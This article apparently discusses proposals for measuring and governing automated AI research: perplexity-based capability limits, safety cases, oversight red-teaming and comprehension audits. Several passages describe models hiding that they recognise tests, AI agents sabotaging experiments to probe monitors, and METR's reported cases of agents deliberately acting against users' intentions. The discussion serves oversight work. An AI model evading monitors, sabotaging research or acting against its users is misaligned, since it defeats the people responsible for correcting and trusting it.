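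The network of government AI safety institutes would help develop the measures, and each country would decide whether to make them law. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Urges US To Lead Global Safety Standards For Frontier AI* notes that the standards would not automatically create licensing or compulsory reviews before release. OpenAI had taken a similar position in a June policy blueprint, which proposed that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluate the most capable models. CAISI could recommend safeguards but not block a deployment, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*.

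A trigger based on human oversight could catch changes that capability thresholds miss. For example, a standard might require a review whenever people had read less than a fifth of the changes that agents made to training code in the past month. A company that cut back its checks could then trigger a review even if its models had not improved. But it could avoid the review by having staff open each change and approve it without much thought. Measuring how many planted errors staff found would be more reliable than counting the changes they opened.

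Averages could also mislead. The median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October, at list prices, while a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth. If the heaviest users check the smallest share of their agents' work, the typical researcher could check a large share even though most of the work overall went unchecked. A useful standard would therefore weight its measure by the amount of agent work or report the heaviest users separately.

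Companies would first have to agree on what they were measuring. Mint, citing the Associated Press, notes that some laboratories count any use of AI to build better models as recursive self-improvement, while others mean a fully autonomous process. Laboratories have met the broad definition for years, and OpenAI says nothing happening today meets the narrow one. A yes-or-no measure based on either definition would hardly change during the period that matters most.

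Sarma and colleagues identify three figures that laboratories don't systematically report: the share of research that AI automates, the computing power used for experiments that AI directs, and how much of the improvement in models comes from AI's ideas. Computing power is probably the easiest to verify, since companies already track it closely. But none of the three would show whether people understood the experiments.

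The consequences of a review are unsettled too. Lehane writes that developers should meet certain safety bars even if doing so slows capability growth. If the reviewing body can only make recommendations, the company still decides whether to slow down. According to thezvi, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027. It could put more pressure on companies if its members agreed to publish review results.

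### A capability limit tied to monitoring

In his November essay, Pachocki proposes holding developers below a limit based on perplexity and other measures until their monitoring reaches a concrete milestone, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring. OpenAI's proposal for shared thresholds builds on this essay.

OpenAI tracks the logarithm of perplexity on text it keeps out of training. The figure was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. A model at about 0.76 began to produce what OpenAI calls groundbreaking results in mathematics, and Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities between 0.70 and 0.68. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity fell only from about 2.7 to 2.1 between GPT-3.5 and the mathematics model. Small differences would therefore matter a great deal in setting a limit, but developers currently measure perplexity on different data. PYMNTS's *OpenAI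 Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Microsoft's AI chief also objected that laboratories' scores are not directly comparable.

OpenAI's own perplexity scores show how much the metric can miss. They changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, as thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Reasoning models arrived in that time, so a limit set just beyond GPT-4's score would not have slowed them. Two models trained from the same base also have the same base score, even if only one of them hides what it has done. Pachocki acknowledges that the metric leaves out gains from chain-of-thought reasoning, which is presumably why he wants other measures alongside it.

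The milestone needs as much work as the limit. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), citing Reuters, says the proposal doesn't specify the milestone, how anyone would measure it or who would verify it. A successor to chain-of-thought monitoring could work well on current models but poorly on those beyond the limit. Testing it on models trained to evade it would give some protection against that.

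### Safety cases before training continues

OpenAI's late-September proposal to require safety documentation before frontier training runs continue draws on safety cases, an older practice that *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces to safety-critical industries. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" in a statement quoted in The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. OpenAI concedes that safety cases for AI are hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings complexity that nobody designed.

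The guidelines cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. Among other things, OpenAI recommends that developers:

- track whether models recognise tests, and set levels of recognition that would block training from going ahead;
- keep the chain of thought hidden from automated graders, so that training doesn't teach models to disguise it;
- use checkpoints from frontier runs, after a safety analysis, to look for gaps in the isolation around training;
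- store agents' transcripts where nobody can alter them;
- connect monitors to an alert that calls a member of staff and automatically pauses the run.

These points concern correctability much more directly than a test of research skill does. The automatic pause addresses the failure of 20 September, when a run continued long after OpenAI's monitors had flagged it. Unalterable transcripts would help people trace misbehaviour discovered late.

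OpenAI would do most of the judging itself. It says its safety determinations "may be" reviewed with its Safety Advisory Group and overseen by a board committee. Pachocki wants developers to agree on norms for testing advanced models and for challenging one another's safety arguments by the time anyone first uses the models. A rival's engineers would know where to look for weaknesses, though they might also have commercial reasons to overstate them.

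Blocking levels for test recognition could produce misleading evidence. If a developer counts how often a model mentions that it is being tested and adjusts the training until the count is low enough, the model may only learn to stop mentioning it. The UK AI Security Institute's comparison of Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 shows that mentions can fall while recognition rises. Developers would need to check recognition independently, for example by asking the model afterwards or examining its internal activity.

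The guidelines also leave out internal and external deployment. A research agent could finish training under a sound safety case and then receive wider permissions than the case assumed. OpenAI partly addresses this by separately requiring a safety review at each stage. thezvi doubts that fully implementing the guidelines would necessarily be enough, but thinks it would put the industry "miles ahead" of current practice.

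### Tests of oversight itself

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes fourteen metrics to track how far AI has automated research, how fast AI is progressing and how oversight is changing. It considers both how much AI helps with oversight and how much additional oversight AI systems require. Oversight gets worse when the need for it grows faster than AI's help with it, so a company that published only its number of automated reviews would leave out how much oversight its systems needed.

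One of the metrics compares the scores of people alone, AI alone, and a team of both on research tasks. If AI alone scores 70 and the team scores 85, people are still contributing something, which may include catching the AI's mistakes. If AI alone later reaches 85 and the team still scores 85, people may have become unnecessary for the task or may no longer understand it well enough to help, and the scores would be the same in either case. The result also depends on how the experimenters let people and AI work together.

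Another proposal, oversight red-teaming, comes closest to measuring whether an attempt at subversion would succeed. A company directs an AI to sabotage experiments or otherwise subvert research, and checks whether the oversight systems it actually uses catch it. Ruling out rare misses takes many trials. If the systems catch all of 300 independent attempts, the rate of misses could still be as high as about 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Showing that the rate was below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 attempts without a miss. The result would apply only to the kinds of sabotage the company had thought to try, and only if the model had used its full ability in the attempts.

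*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) argues that red-teaming, as described, mainly tests automated systems and doesn't show whether the people involved understand the work. It finds a similar gap in "oversight effectiveness retrospectives", in which a company works out how much human and automated review each discovered defect received. Retrospectives can reveal that people have stopped reading certain kinds of code, but only after something has gone wrong and someone has found the defect. More broadly, the paper argues that none of these metrics comes with a clear level at which automation becomes excessive.

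Incident counts are another possible measure. On 16 October, three US agencies published voluntary guidance defining a "control incident" as a significant action by a highly capable agent that breaches the limits on its task or on human oversight without being directed to. METR had already documented 44 cases at four large companies of agents deliberately acting against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR wants outside researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with access to the models and their training data.

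A count of incidents can be hard to interpret on its own. *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* (Santoro, 2026) explains that a rise in reported harms could mean more failures, better detection, better reporting or simply more use. If incidents doubled from 44 to 88 while agents worked eleven times as many hours, the rate per hour would fall by about 82%. The AI Security Institute's result is easier to interpret because it includes the total number of runs as well as the number that went wrong.

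An incident rate still leaves out incidents that nobody notices. One long-term goal at Anthropic is for released Claude models to only rarely commit egregious violations of their constitution, the company's published principles for Claude, unless a user explicitly jailbreaks them. The goal covers violations in real use that "Claude itself could detect". Real use is a better source of evidence than staged tests, but if a new model were harder for Claude to monitor, Anthropic could appear closer to its goal because Claude was missing more violations.

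Comprehension audits would instead test people's understanding. An auditor might pick a recent change that agents had made to the training code and ask the researcher responsible to explain it without AI help, then predict what would happen if part of it were removed. Running the altered code would show whether the prediction was right. A company could do this itself, but staff would find it harder to prepare if an outsider chose the changes at random. The audit could still mislead if each researcher understood their own part but nobody understood how the parts worked together. A researcher might also fully understand an agent's work but have no authority to stop it.
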